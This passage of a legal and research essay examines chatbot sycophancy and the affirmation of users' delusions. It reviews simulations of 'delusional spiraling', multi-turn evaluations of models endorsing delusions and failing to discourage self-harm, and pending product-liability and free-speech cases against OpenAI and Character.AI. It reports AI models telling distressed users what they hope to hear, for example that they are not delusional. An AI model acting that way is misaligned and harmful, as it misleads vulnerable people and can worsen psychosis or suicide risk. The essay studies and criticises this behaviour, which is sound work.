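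Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even slanted advice contains useful information, and that people used to chatbots allow for the slant. They also sent the tasks' opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. Participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, but they compared a typical level of sycophancy with very little, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with a great deal. People may like some agreement but tire of too much, which would explain both results.

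The study by Cheng and colleagues is closer to most cases of harmful affirmation, because its participants had a personal stake in being right. But it compared two chatbots and had no group that thought about the conflict alone, so it cannot show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot. Neither study included people with delusions or measured anything as serious as violence.

### How repeated agreement can mislead a rational user

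Agreement alone can convince someone of a falsehood, even if each step of the reasoning looks sensible. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that his neighbours are watching him. He mentions this to a chatbot, and it agrees. He takes this as evidence, because he thinks the chatbot is three times as likely to agree if the suspicion is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 3).

By the rules of probability, he should multiply his odds by 3 each time the chatbot agrees. He starts at odds of 1 to 9, or 10%. The first agreement takes him to 3 to 9, or 25%, the second to 50%, the third to 75% and the fourth to 90%. His arithmetic is correct, but if the chatbot would have agreed whatever the facts were, the true likelihood ratio was 1, not 3, and he should still be at 10%.

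A more sceptical user might assume that half of the replies are automatic agreement, and that in the other half the chatbot agrees 75% of the time if the suspicion is true and 25% if it is false. Each agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, and four of them raise his confidence only to about 30%. If all the replies are in fact automatic, even this user has tripled his confidence without any evidence.

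Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a fuller version of this idea. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, someone who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She begins undecided between a true and a false claim, and the conversation runs for 100 rounds:

1. The user states an opinion. The more confident she is in a claim, the more likely she is to voice it.
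2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. An impartial reply reports one piece at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
4. The user updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies and ran 10,000 conversations at each level. They counted a "catastrophic delusional spiral" whenever the user became at least 99% confident of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when 10% of replies were sycophantic, and to half of the users when all replies were. The chatbot had no goal of persuading users, but those who drifted towards the false claim voiced it more often and so received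 more support for it.

They also tried two remedies. The first was to forbid the chatbot to state falsehoods. This reduced the number of spirals, but the chatbot could still cause them by selecting only true facts that suited the user. The second was to tell the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic and let her estimate how much. This also helped, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, spirals remained more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above that level, she noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the replies. Even with both remedies together, sycophancy raised the risk of spirals, because selectively chosen facts are harder to spot than made-up ones.

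These results concern an imaginary user, so they cannot establish what happened to a real one. The model also assumes that the chatbot is her only source of information, so it fits an isolated person better than one whose friends' doubts give her other evidence to weigh. Real people often do better than the naive version of Chandra and colleagues' user. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, for example, seem to have discounted sycophancy successfully.

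The simulations are most useful against the argument that only a careless or irrational person could be led into a delusion by a chatbot. They also make it harder for a company to defend itself by showing that each of the chatbot's statements was accurate. A chatbot could tell the tenant who wants to sue her landlord only true things about cases that tenants have won, and still badly mislead her about her own case.

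### Delusions in long conversations

The simulated chatbot affirmed its user at a fixed rate, but in real products the rate can change during a conversation. Several teams tested this in 2026 by presenting models with signs of delusion. For *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues wrote a 116-turn conversation in which a user comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. Nicholls explained in Futurism's *Hammer of Witches* that the user starts with something closer to curiosity and escalates as the replies validate each idea. The team tested five models at the first message, after 50 turns and at the end. 404 Media reported that GPT-4o and the tested versions of Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok showed the highest risk, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did better.

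For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, in late 2025. The messages came from an invented user who was stressed, isolated and sliding towards psychosis. Claude Haiku 4.5 first treated the conversation as a possible mental health problem on day 3, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7 and GPT-4o on day 22. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, never did. The researchers ran only one conversation per model, so the exact days are less informative than the wide spread between models.

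*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used the most realistic material, conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Each model received a conversation up to a certain message and wrote the next reply. A second AI model then judged whether the reply showed behaviour such as endorsing a delusion. Such behaviour appeared in 50% of GPT-4o's replies and 64% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but only 16% of those from GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model. Newer and larger models were not consistently safer, however. The researchers deliberately chose harmful passages, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

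With 350 earlier messages added, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%. A company that tests its chatbot only on single messages or short exchanges could therefore underestimate the danger to heavy users such as Soelberg.

One likely reason is that a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it has affirmed a belief fifty times, another affirmation is a natural continuation. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026), a small study, found a pattern that fits this explanation but did not test the explanation itself. The models, which included Anthropic's recent Claude Haiku 5.5, correctly criticised delusional claims presented on their own but affirmed the same claims in conversation. When Luthra prompted them to be honest,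 they pushed back for a few turns and then returned to agreeing.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes what may happen inside a model when it affirms a user's false beliefs. The researchers tracked an internal measure of how closely Qwen 3 32B, an open Chinese model, kept to its usual assistant character. In one conversation, the measure fell as a user insisted that the AI was conscious, and the model began to support the user's delusions. When the researchers kept the measure from falling too far, the model replied more cautiously.

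Memory can carry the effect from one conversation to the next. Many chatbots store notes about a user and add them to later chats, so a new conversation may start with the user's beliefs already in the model's input. In May 2025 OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) later linked stored user profiles to more agreement in several models, though not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because it wrote poor profiles. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with plain chat history across five models and found more sycophancy with the memory systems. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from past conversations.

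If ChatGPT kept such notes on Soelberg, they could matter as much in discovery as the missing chats, because a reply that looks like a spontaneous endorsement in a short video may have depended on something he told the program weeks earlier.

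## Whether a chatbot is a product and its agreement a defect

The estates of Soelberg and his mother can use strict product liability only if ChatGPT is a product. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service", even in a proceeding titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. If OpenAI is right, the estates keep their negligence claims but have to prove that the company was careless.

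### Products, services and ideas

Product liability law developed around physical goods such as ladders and cars. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that many courts consult, defines a product as tangible property sold for use or consumption. Other things can count if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way. Services do not count, which is why a patient who sues a surgeon normally has to prove negligence.

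The leading case on whether ideas can be products is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1991. Two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had gathered with the help of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. They argued that the book was a defective product because it described deadly species incorrectly. The court accepted that a book is a product as a physical object, but held that the ideas in it are not. The judges feared that liability without fault would deter people from sharing ideas.

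The mushroom hunters cited earlier decisions that had treated aeronautical charts as products after planes crashed. The court replied that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while their encyclopedia was more like a book about how to use one. It added that software might be a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed for. Both sides in a chatbot case can therefore use *Winter*. The defendant can argue that the user received words, as the mushroom hunters did, and the plaintiff can argue that the words came from software.

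Courts have split over whether social media, the nearest modern comparison, is a product. National Law Review contrasts two 2023 decisions. A California state court dismissed a design claim because Facebook connects its users, which made it more like a service than a product. A federal judge in California declined to classify whole platforms and considered each disputed function separately.

### The *Garcia* ruling

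Character.AI is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters, many created by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, took his own life in February 2024 after months of using the app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued its maker, Character Technologies, in federal court that October. She alleged he had become obsessed with the chatbots and had sent them many messages about suicidal thoughts, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. She called the app defectively designed and inherently dangerous. The company argued that strict liability does not apply to software.

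On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the design claim. Garcia's allegations concerned both content, such as the characters' remarks about suicide, and the design of the app, including its lack of age checks. Conway reasoned that conversations may have harmed Sewell, but that "these harmful interactions were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it.

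Judge Conway accepted only part of the claim as a product claim, and on free speech she merely declined to protect the chatbot's output at that stage. Her decision was therefore narrower than the title of one report, *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025), suggests. She let most of the claims against Google and the app's founders proceed, and in July 2025 she refused to allow an early appeal. In January 2026 the parties, along with families from several other states, agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. No jury considered whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may follow it but do not have to.

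### "You are not delusional"

Age checks were an easy example for Conway because they have nothing to do with what a character says. Agreement is harder to classify. Suppose a man who believes his mother is spying on him asks a chatbot whether he is ill, and it answers, "You are not delusional."

A company's lawyer would call the chatbot's sentence an idea, because it is a claim about the man's mind and can harm him only if he understands and believes it. The mushroom encyclopedia harmed its readers in the same way. A friend or a self-help book could have told him the same thing, and nobody would call either a defective product. The lawyer would also argue that engineers cannot repair the chatbot without making it express a different idea, so a court that orders a repair is judging the idea. The lawyer would add that Conway's reasoning goes too far. Design makes every reply possible, and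 if that made each harmful reply a product defect, no harmful reply would count as an idea.

The man's lawyer would describe the chatbot's reply as a result of the defect, which is a tendency to tell users what they hope to hear. The developer produced that tendency through its choice of training examples and reward signals. The encyclopedia printed the same words for every reader, and its author presumably believed them. Nobody at the chatbot company wrote this reply, and a user with the same symptoms who hoped to be told he was ill might have received the opposite answer. A product that only provides information can still be defective, as a bathroom scale would be if it displayed whatever weight its owner hoped for.

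The man has the better argument if he can prove such a pattern. If he has only a screenshot, he is complaining about one bad sentence, and *Winter* is an obstacle to his claim. His comparison with the scale also requires a correct answer to check the chatbot's answer against. A diagnosis or a legal deadline has one, but a religious vision does not, so it is harder to call a chatbot inaccurate when it endorses a user's sense of divine purpose.

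### Two tests for a design defect

California courts will decide many of the pending cases. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's supreme court held that a plaintiff can prove a design defect in either of two ways.

The first, the consumer expectations test, asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court limited this test to dangers that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Jurors know without an expert that a car should not explode at a traffic light, but not how its frame should bend in a particular collision.

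People do expect some flattery from chatbots, as Conlon and Schwardmann's participants apparently did. But few people would expect a chatbot to tell a man in a psychotic episode that his printer is watching him, so a plaintiff has a stronger case with a narrow claim about delusions than with a broad one about flattery. OpenAI can argue under *Soule* that jurors have no everyday experience of how a language model should respond to psychosis. As ordinary consumers learn from news reports that chatbots flatter people, they also come to expect less safety, so the consumer expectations test perversely becomes more favorable to the company even though its product hasn't changed.

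Under the other test, jurors weigh the design's risks against its benefits. They consider how serious and how likely the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, how much it would have cost, and what users would have lost with it. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Many other states put the burden on the plaintiff, who must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

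The harm in these cases is clearly grave, but its likelihood is uncertain. The plaintiffs' petition to the Superior Court of California cites OpenAI's figure of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. With that many users, affirmation could seriously injure 700 people even if the risk to each user were only one in a million.

That does not settle the matter for OpenAI, because the test compares ChatGPT with a less agreeable ChatGPT, not with no chatbot at all, so the relevant benefit is what the extra agreement adds. Some paying customers valued it enough to ask for GPT-4o back. A more serious drawback of the less agreeable design is that a chatbot trained to doubt its users would sometimes doubt them wrongly. A woman whose husband really is tracking her phone, for example, needs a chatbot that takes her suspicion seriously.

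Plaintiffs may find it hardest to prove that a safer design was feasible. National Law Review quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in April 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a generative model chooses certain words over others. A company could argue that no identifiable part of the model produced the harmful reply, so the plaintiff cannot say what the company should have built differently.

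An alternative design can, however, be another version of the whole model. OpenAI, for example, replaced the sycophantic update with an earlier version of GPT-4o. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o. The timing they allege suggests an existing alternative, the model ChatGPT used before the upgrade, but they would still have to show that it was safer.

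GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o in the tests by Moore and colleagues. Plaintiffs could use that as evidence too, but a jury has to consider what was feasible when OpenAI supplied GPT-4o. The two Soelberg estates face different rules on such evidence. California courts admit later safety improvements in strict liability cases, so the bank could show them to a jury. The federal rules that govern Lyons's suit exclude them as proof of a defect, but allow them as proof that a safer design was feasible if OpenAI disputes that.

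### Testing whether an answer follows the user's wishes

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* proposes a way to prove that a model is sycophantic, using *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* as an example. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen the settlement, and he refused because she had signed a release. She uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it told her that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and, according to Nippon's complaint, filed a motion that ChatGPT had drafted, followed by dozens of other filings in two lawsuits. Nippon wants an Illinois court to stop OpenAI from practising law in the state.

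*Designed to Agree* divides such a conversation into four stages:

1. The chatbot explains the law with the user's facts in mind.
2. It applies the law to her case.
3. It changes its assessment to suit the conclusion she wants.
4. It recommends action or drafts a legal document.

Sycophancy is the third stage. Agreement alone does not prove it, because the user may be right. A personalised answer does not prove it either, because the answer should take account of the user's circumstances.

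The proposed counterfactual test changes one thing and observes what follows. Testers give the model the same letter, facts and neutral request to assess the letter, once with a hint that the user hopes the letter is wrong and once without. They compare the answers' conclusions, confidence, legal authorities, treatment of unfavourable law and recommended action. Then they change a fact that should matter, such as whether the user signed the release, and check that the answer changes. They repeat the test many times and over whole conversations, since a model can pass on a single question and drift later.

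Suppose the testers run each version 100 times. The model calls the letter manipulative in 15 runs without the hint and in 60 with it. The 45-percentage-point gap measures its sensitivity to her wishes. If its answers barely change when the testers remove the signature, the model is also ignoring the fact that should decide the answer. A model that defended the lawyer in every run would show no gap, but it would also fail if it kept defending him without the signature. *Designed to Agree* counts automatic disagreement as equally defective and scores a refusal to answer as an answer.

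This test can show the pattern a plaintiff needs to get around *Winter* without asking a jury whether an idea is dangerous. It is harder to use on delusions than on legal letters. When a man writes that his mother is spying on him, the same sentence makes a factual claim and reveals what he wants to hear. Testers could keep the blinking printer constant and vary only the answer he hopes for. They would also have to score the model's conclusion separately from its tone, because a good reply to a frightened man should be gentler than a reply to someone who is merely curious about printers. Nobody has established how large a gap makes a product legally defective.

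*Designed to Agree* also suggests safeguards that a plaintiff could offer as an alternative design. Before giving individual advice or drafting a document for filing, the chatbot would ask for missing facts, separate the user's assertions from the record and raise counterarguments. If a deadline, possible criminal charges or an existing lawyer came up, it would stop and refer the user to a lawyer. Dela Torre's conversation would have triggered both responses. *Designed to Agree* rejects the simpler design of refusing at the first personal question, because some people cannot afford any other legal help.

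*Designed to Agree* treats Nippon's dispute as a matter of product liability. But Nippon's loss is purely financial, and courts in Illinois, as in most states, generally do not compensate such losses through product liability. The tenant who lost her savings in a hopeless suit would have the same difficulty. Strict liability is most useful to people who have suffered physical injury, even though preference sensitivity may be easiest to demonstrate in legal and financial conversations.

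### Failure to warn

A company can also be liable for selling a product without an adequate warning. Under strict liability in California, the plaintiff has to show that the risk was known, or that the best scientific knowledge available at the time would have revealed it. A negligence claim depends on what a reasonably careful company would have known and done. Under either theory, the company doesn't have to warn about an obvious danger.

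The date of a conversation matters for this claim. For conversations after OpenAI's public statement of 2 May 2025, the company could hardly argue that the danger to users was unknowable. For earlier ones, plaintiffs can use the published research on sycophancy, which dates from at least 2023, and any internal documents they obtain in discovery.

ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes. That covers random errors, and a sensible user would respond by asking again or checking the details. But sycophantic errors are biased towards what the user already thinks, so asking again with the same framing will tend to produce the same answer. An adequate warning would have to describe this bias towards the user's own views.

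The plaintiff must also show that a warning would have made a difference. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, knowing about sycophancy only partly protected users, and a man who already believes in a conspiracy may decide that the warning is part of it. Warnings are therefore more likely to help people at an early stage, or parents deciding whether a child should have an account, than someone in Soelberg's condition. His mother did not use ChatGPT, so a warning could have protected her only by changing his behaviour or by reaching her in some other way. Design is also the more important claim because, under the *Restatement*, a company cannot substitute a warning for a safer design it could reasonably have adopted.

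### Companion chatbots and the objections

The case for product liability looks stronger for companions, which are chatbots that companies offer as friends or partners. In *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, Gordon-Tapiero argues that companies build them to maximise profit by encouraging engagement and dependency, and that the most vulnerable users suffer most. A companion designed this way could count as defective, and a company that knows its product harms vulnerable users should at least warn them. Gordon-Tapiero favours product liability because it lets courts develop standards case by case and gives companies a reason to make companions safer, while users keep the benefits.

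Her argument fits strict liability imperfectly. A jury applying strict liability examines the product, not the maker's motive, and a companion designed for profit may still be safe. Engagement alone is also poor evidence of a defect, because people return to useful products as well as addictive ones. Lonely users value a companion's warmth, so a jury weighing risks against benefits might reject an alternative design that removed it. Her proposal works best for features that have little value to users, such as messages that discourage them from ending a conversation.

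State law may also require physical injury, which many users cannot show. Mondaq reports that in *De Leon v. DraftKings*, a federal court in New York dismissed claims that a gambling app's design had caused addiction, because the state's product liability law requires such an injury. A companion chatbot user who became dependent or delusional without physical harm would face the same objection in New York.

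Gradual development through the courts also has drawbacks. Each company learns the standard only after somebody has been hurt, and a settlement like the one in *Garcia* ends a case before a court has set a standard. Gordon-Tapiero's approach depends on some plaintiffs refusing to settle, or on a group of cases large enough that a few reach trial.

### The coordinated California cases

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which had also represented Garcia, filed seven suits against OpenAI in California. Eight days later they asked the state's courts to put these and the earlier suit by Adam Raine's parents before one judge. The proceeding became Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431 (JCCP 5431). Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and motions that the cases share, but each plaintiff keeps a separate claim.

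The petition lists strict liability and negligence claims in every case, for both design and failure to warn, along with claims under the Unfair Competition Law. It attributes dependency to features such as memory of intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy and round-the-clock availability. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* reports five wrongful death suits among the first eight. Four of them also allege negligence on the ground that OpenAI broke California's criminal law against aiding or encouraging suicide.

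The other three plaintiffs, Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin, are alive and allege delusional disorders. Their cases could test affirmation more directly than the suicide cases, some of which also involve complaints about instructions. Irwin's amended complaint (Tech Justice Law, 2025) calls ChatGPT-4o the "specific defective product at issue". By naming a model, his lawyers focus on something OpenAI built and released rather than on the chatbot's individual sentences.

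The reported rulings in JCCP 5431 up to December 2026 are procedural:

- **3 February.** Judge Stephen Murphy issued the order that coordinated and paused the first twelve cases. OpenAI had supported the request, while the Raines and the bank had opposed it. He left out a thirteenth suit because he had no confirmation of proper notice.
- **March.** The Judicial Council, which oversees the state's courts, agreed to coordinate the cases. Mealey's' *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) gives the initial number as ten, although Murphy's order lists twelve.
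- **24 July.** At a hearing in San Francisco, a judge began to plan the litigation. Plaintiffs' lawyers expected about two dozen suits to grow to 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*.
- **Early August.** Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) adds that he threatened to restructure the team if its members did not cooperate.

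None of these orders decides whether ChatGPT is a product or whether sycophancy is a defect. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

The newer suits vary more than the proceeding's title suggests. Bernard and Hendrix describe four that private plaintiffs filed on 14 October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who took his own life. Tech Justice Law (2026) alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), his father says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. If the chatbot introduced the belief rather than affirmed it, a finding that sycophancy is a defect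 would help his family less than it would help Irwin. Schulman may have to let some cases rest on different defects, even though they involve the same company and similar products.

### The Los Angeles social media verdict

Lawyers for chatbot plaintiffs often cite a trial over social media addiction, which began in Los Angeles in January 2026 before Judge Carolyn Kuhl. A young woman known in court as K.G.M. alleged that features of Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. In March the jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligence, including negligent design and failure to warn. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

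The verdict shows that jurors will hold a technology company responsible for harmful design, but it does not show that an app is a product. Kuhl had ruled in 2023 that social media platforms are not products under product liability law, and had let the plaintiffs proceed with negligence claims instead. K.G.M.'s lawyers therefore had to prove that the companies were careless. A jury's verdict also does not bind other courts.

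If Schulman follows Kuhl and rejects the product label, chatbot plaintiffs can still ask a jury to examine ChatGPT's design. Their proof will be more complicated because they cannot explain sycophancy without mentioning what the chatbot tells people, whereas K.G.M.'s lawyers could explain autoplay or endless scrolling without mentioning the content of any video.

### The European Union's answer

European legislators have settled part of this dispute. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, lists software as a product. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Its recitals, the explanatory text before the binding articles, make clear that software includes AI systems and programs that people use over the internet as a service. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a "software-based service" would therefore not help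 it in Europe.

The recitals also exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. The EU's highest court made a similar distinction in 2021, in a case resembling *Winter*. An Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when the columnist meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. So a European judge may also have to decide whether a chatbot's statement "you are not delusional" is information or a software malfunction.

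A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, its ability to learn after release and the specific needs of its intended users. The injured person does not have to prove fault. Compensation covers death and physical injury. It also covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, which avoids the problem in *De Leon*, but it does not cover ordinary distress.

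A court can also order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, once the claimant has made a plausible claim. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence looks weak for sycophancy, because research on it has been published for years.

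The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026. Germany's government approved a bill for a new Product Liability Act in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. National judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the state may owe compensation for the delay.

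The new rules could help a plaintiff like Irwin, who alleges that ChatGPT endorsed his theory of faster-than-light travel and reassured him when he showed signs of distress, and that he went to hospital with mania. Suppose the same thing happened to a man in Munich in 2027, after Germany had adopted the directive into law, with a model released that year. His diagnosis would satisfy the requirement of psychological harm. His chat history would probably make his claim plausible enough for disclosure, and he could ask for the company's sycophancy tests. If the tests showed that the model praised amateur physics theories whether or not they made sense, he would have good evidence of a malfunction and a good answer to the argument about information.

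He would still have to persuade the court that the model probably contributed to his illness, unless the court presumed the link. The company might also argue that the old directive applied if it had launched its chatbot years earlier and merely updated the model. Under the recitals, a substantial modification, including one made through a software update, counts as a new release, so the parties would argue over whether the update was substantial. The directive would not help a German in the tenant's position, because it does not cover purely financial loss.

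## Free speech and platform immunity as defences

Even if a judge accepts that ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI can argue that the law bars damages for what ChatGPT wrote. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the power of government, including the courts, over speech. Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, shields online services from liability for content provided by others. Either defence could end a case before a jury hears evidence about sycophancy.

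### The First Amendment argument

Character Technologies raised free speech in January 2025, when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit. Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, summarises its motion, which argued that the First Amendment bars tort liability for harmful speech, "including speech allegedly resulting in suicide". The argument has three premises:

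1. A chatbot's output is speech or, if it is not, users still have a right to receive it.
2. Damages restrict speech. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a state court uses government power when it makes a newspaper pay for what it printed, even if the plaintiff is a private person.
3. The First Amendment protects speech unless an exception applies, such as defamation, fraud or incitement.

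The second premise is settled law. The dispute is about whether a chatbot's replies count as speech, and whether incitement is the only exception that could help someone harmed by those replies.

### Incitement and the suits over songs and games

The modern test for incitement comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader. A state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and the words are likely to produce it. The Court applied the test strictly in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), holding that a protester who shouted that the crowd would take the street later had not advocated imminent action.

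Bereaved families have repeatedly failed to meet this test. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old blamed his suicide on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution". A California appeals court held that the song was not incitement, because Osbourne had not intended to cause any listener's imminent suicide. Courts also dismissed suits that blamed television, a rap album and the video game *Mortal Kombat* for violence, though not always on free speech grounds. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a suit over a school shooting, a federal appeals court ruled mainly that the defendants owed no duty of care and that ideas are not products.

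Character Technologies cited the Osbourne case and a similar one about the game Dungeons & Dragons. Its lawyer wrote in the motion that "the medium makes no difference", Courthouse News reported.

Incitement is even harder to prove against a chatbot company than against a songwriter. The model has no intent that the law recognises, and its developer usually doesn't know the conversation is happening. Plaintiffs therefore have to show that the incitement test does not apply to their claims.

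### What *Garcia* decided and left open

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida held on 21 May 2025 that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller defend the rights of its young male customers. But the company still had to show that its chatbot's output was speech, and she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that it was.

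The company had compared its characters with those in video games, which the Supreme Court held to be protected speech in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Conway replied that protection depended on how chatbots resembled games, and that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech.

She then drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media platforms choose which posts to show. Barrett wrote that an algorithm carries out its owners' expressive choice when they build it to remove posts supporting a particular position. She was less sure that the same is true of an AI tool that is left to determine what is hateful, or an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts they will like. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked closer to that of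 the AI tool.

Barrett's remark about giving users what they like also describes sycophancy fairly well. If a model tells one man that his mother is spying on him and tells another that his mother is not, depending on what each hopes to hear, it is hard to say what view the company is expressing.

Conway left open whether chatbot output falls outside the First Amendment, whether Garcia's claims would fail if the output were speech, and whether Garcia would have to prove incitement. The company could have raised the defence again after the evidence had been gathered, but the settlement ended the case.

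A federal court in Florida may answer some of these questions in *Joshi v. OpenAI*, the suit over the Florida State University shooting. OpenAI moved to dismiss it in September 2026. In October the plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, told the court that the First Amendment did not protect OpenAI from the suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No ruling on the motion had appeared by early December.

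### Calvert's argument for protection

Media law scholar Clay Calvert argues for protecting chatbot output as speech in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He first rejects the product label, arguing that Garcia's case came down to whether a chatbot's words caused harm, however her lawyers framed her claims.

He then relies on *Brown*, in which the Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through familiar devices such as characters and dialogue. He argues that chatbots do the same. In his view, it makes no difference that a user's messages shape the replies, because players also shape what happens in a game, and the Court compared games to choose-your-own-adventure books. Algorithms have long controlled how game characters respond, so he argues that more advanced AI should not change the result.

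Calvert thinks Conway misapplied Barrett's opinion, which concerned how platforms select and remove other people's posts, whereas a chatbot produces new words. More importantly, Barrett asked whether a platform's owners had made an editorial choice, but Conway had accepted that the relevant right belonged to users. Calvert argues that if users have a right to receive the output, it should not matter whether a human chose each word. Calvert also warns that a ruling against protecting the output would deter developers and, because of rare tragedies, limit what millions of people may read.

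His strongest point is about users. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without asking whether the foreigners who produced it had any constitutional rights. Denying protection to chatbot output would also have alarming consequences. In a post republished as Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, the law professor Jane Bambauer asks whether Florida could ban ChatGPT from criticising the state's governor. If the First Amendment didn't cover chatbot output, it is hard to see how it would stop such a ban.

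Free speech protection for chatbot output would not necessarily make OpenAI immune from ordinary tort claims. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, writes that it would probably defeat most of them, including negligence, unless the plaintiff could prove incitement. But that holds only if courts treat a chatbot's private reply to a distressed man as they would a song or a political speech. A court could strike down a law banning chatbots from criticising the governor and still let Soelberg's estate sue OpenAI.

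### Replies to the argument

TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief in *Garcia* that a model's output is not speech because statistical methods produce it without human intent or expressive purpose. The clinic added that copyright law already denies protection to content without a human author. The copyright comparison is weak, because copyright exists largely to reward authors, while the First Amendment also protects readers. The argument about intent is stronger, but it does not address Calvert's point about users' rights. It is also risky for plaintiffs, since they allege elsewhere that OpenAI deliberately trained ChatGPT to be agreeable, which suggests human intent behind its output.

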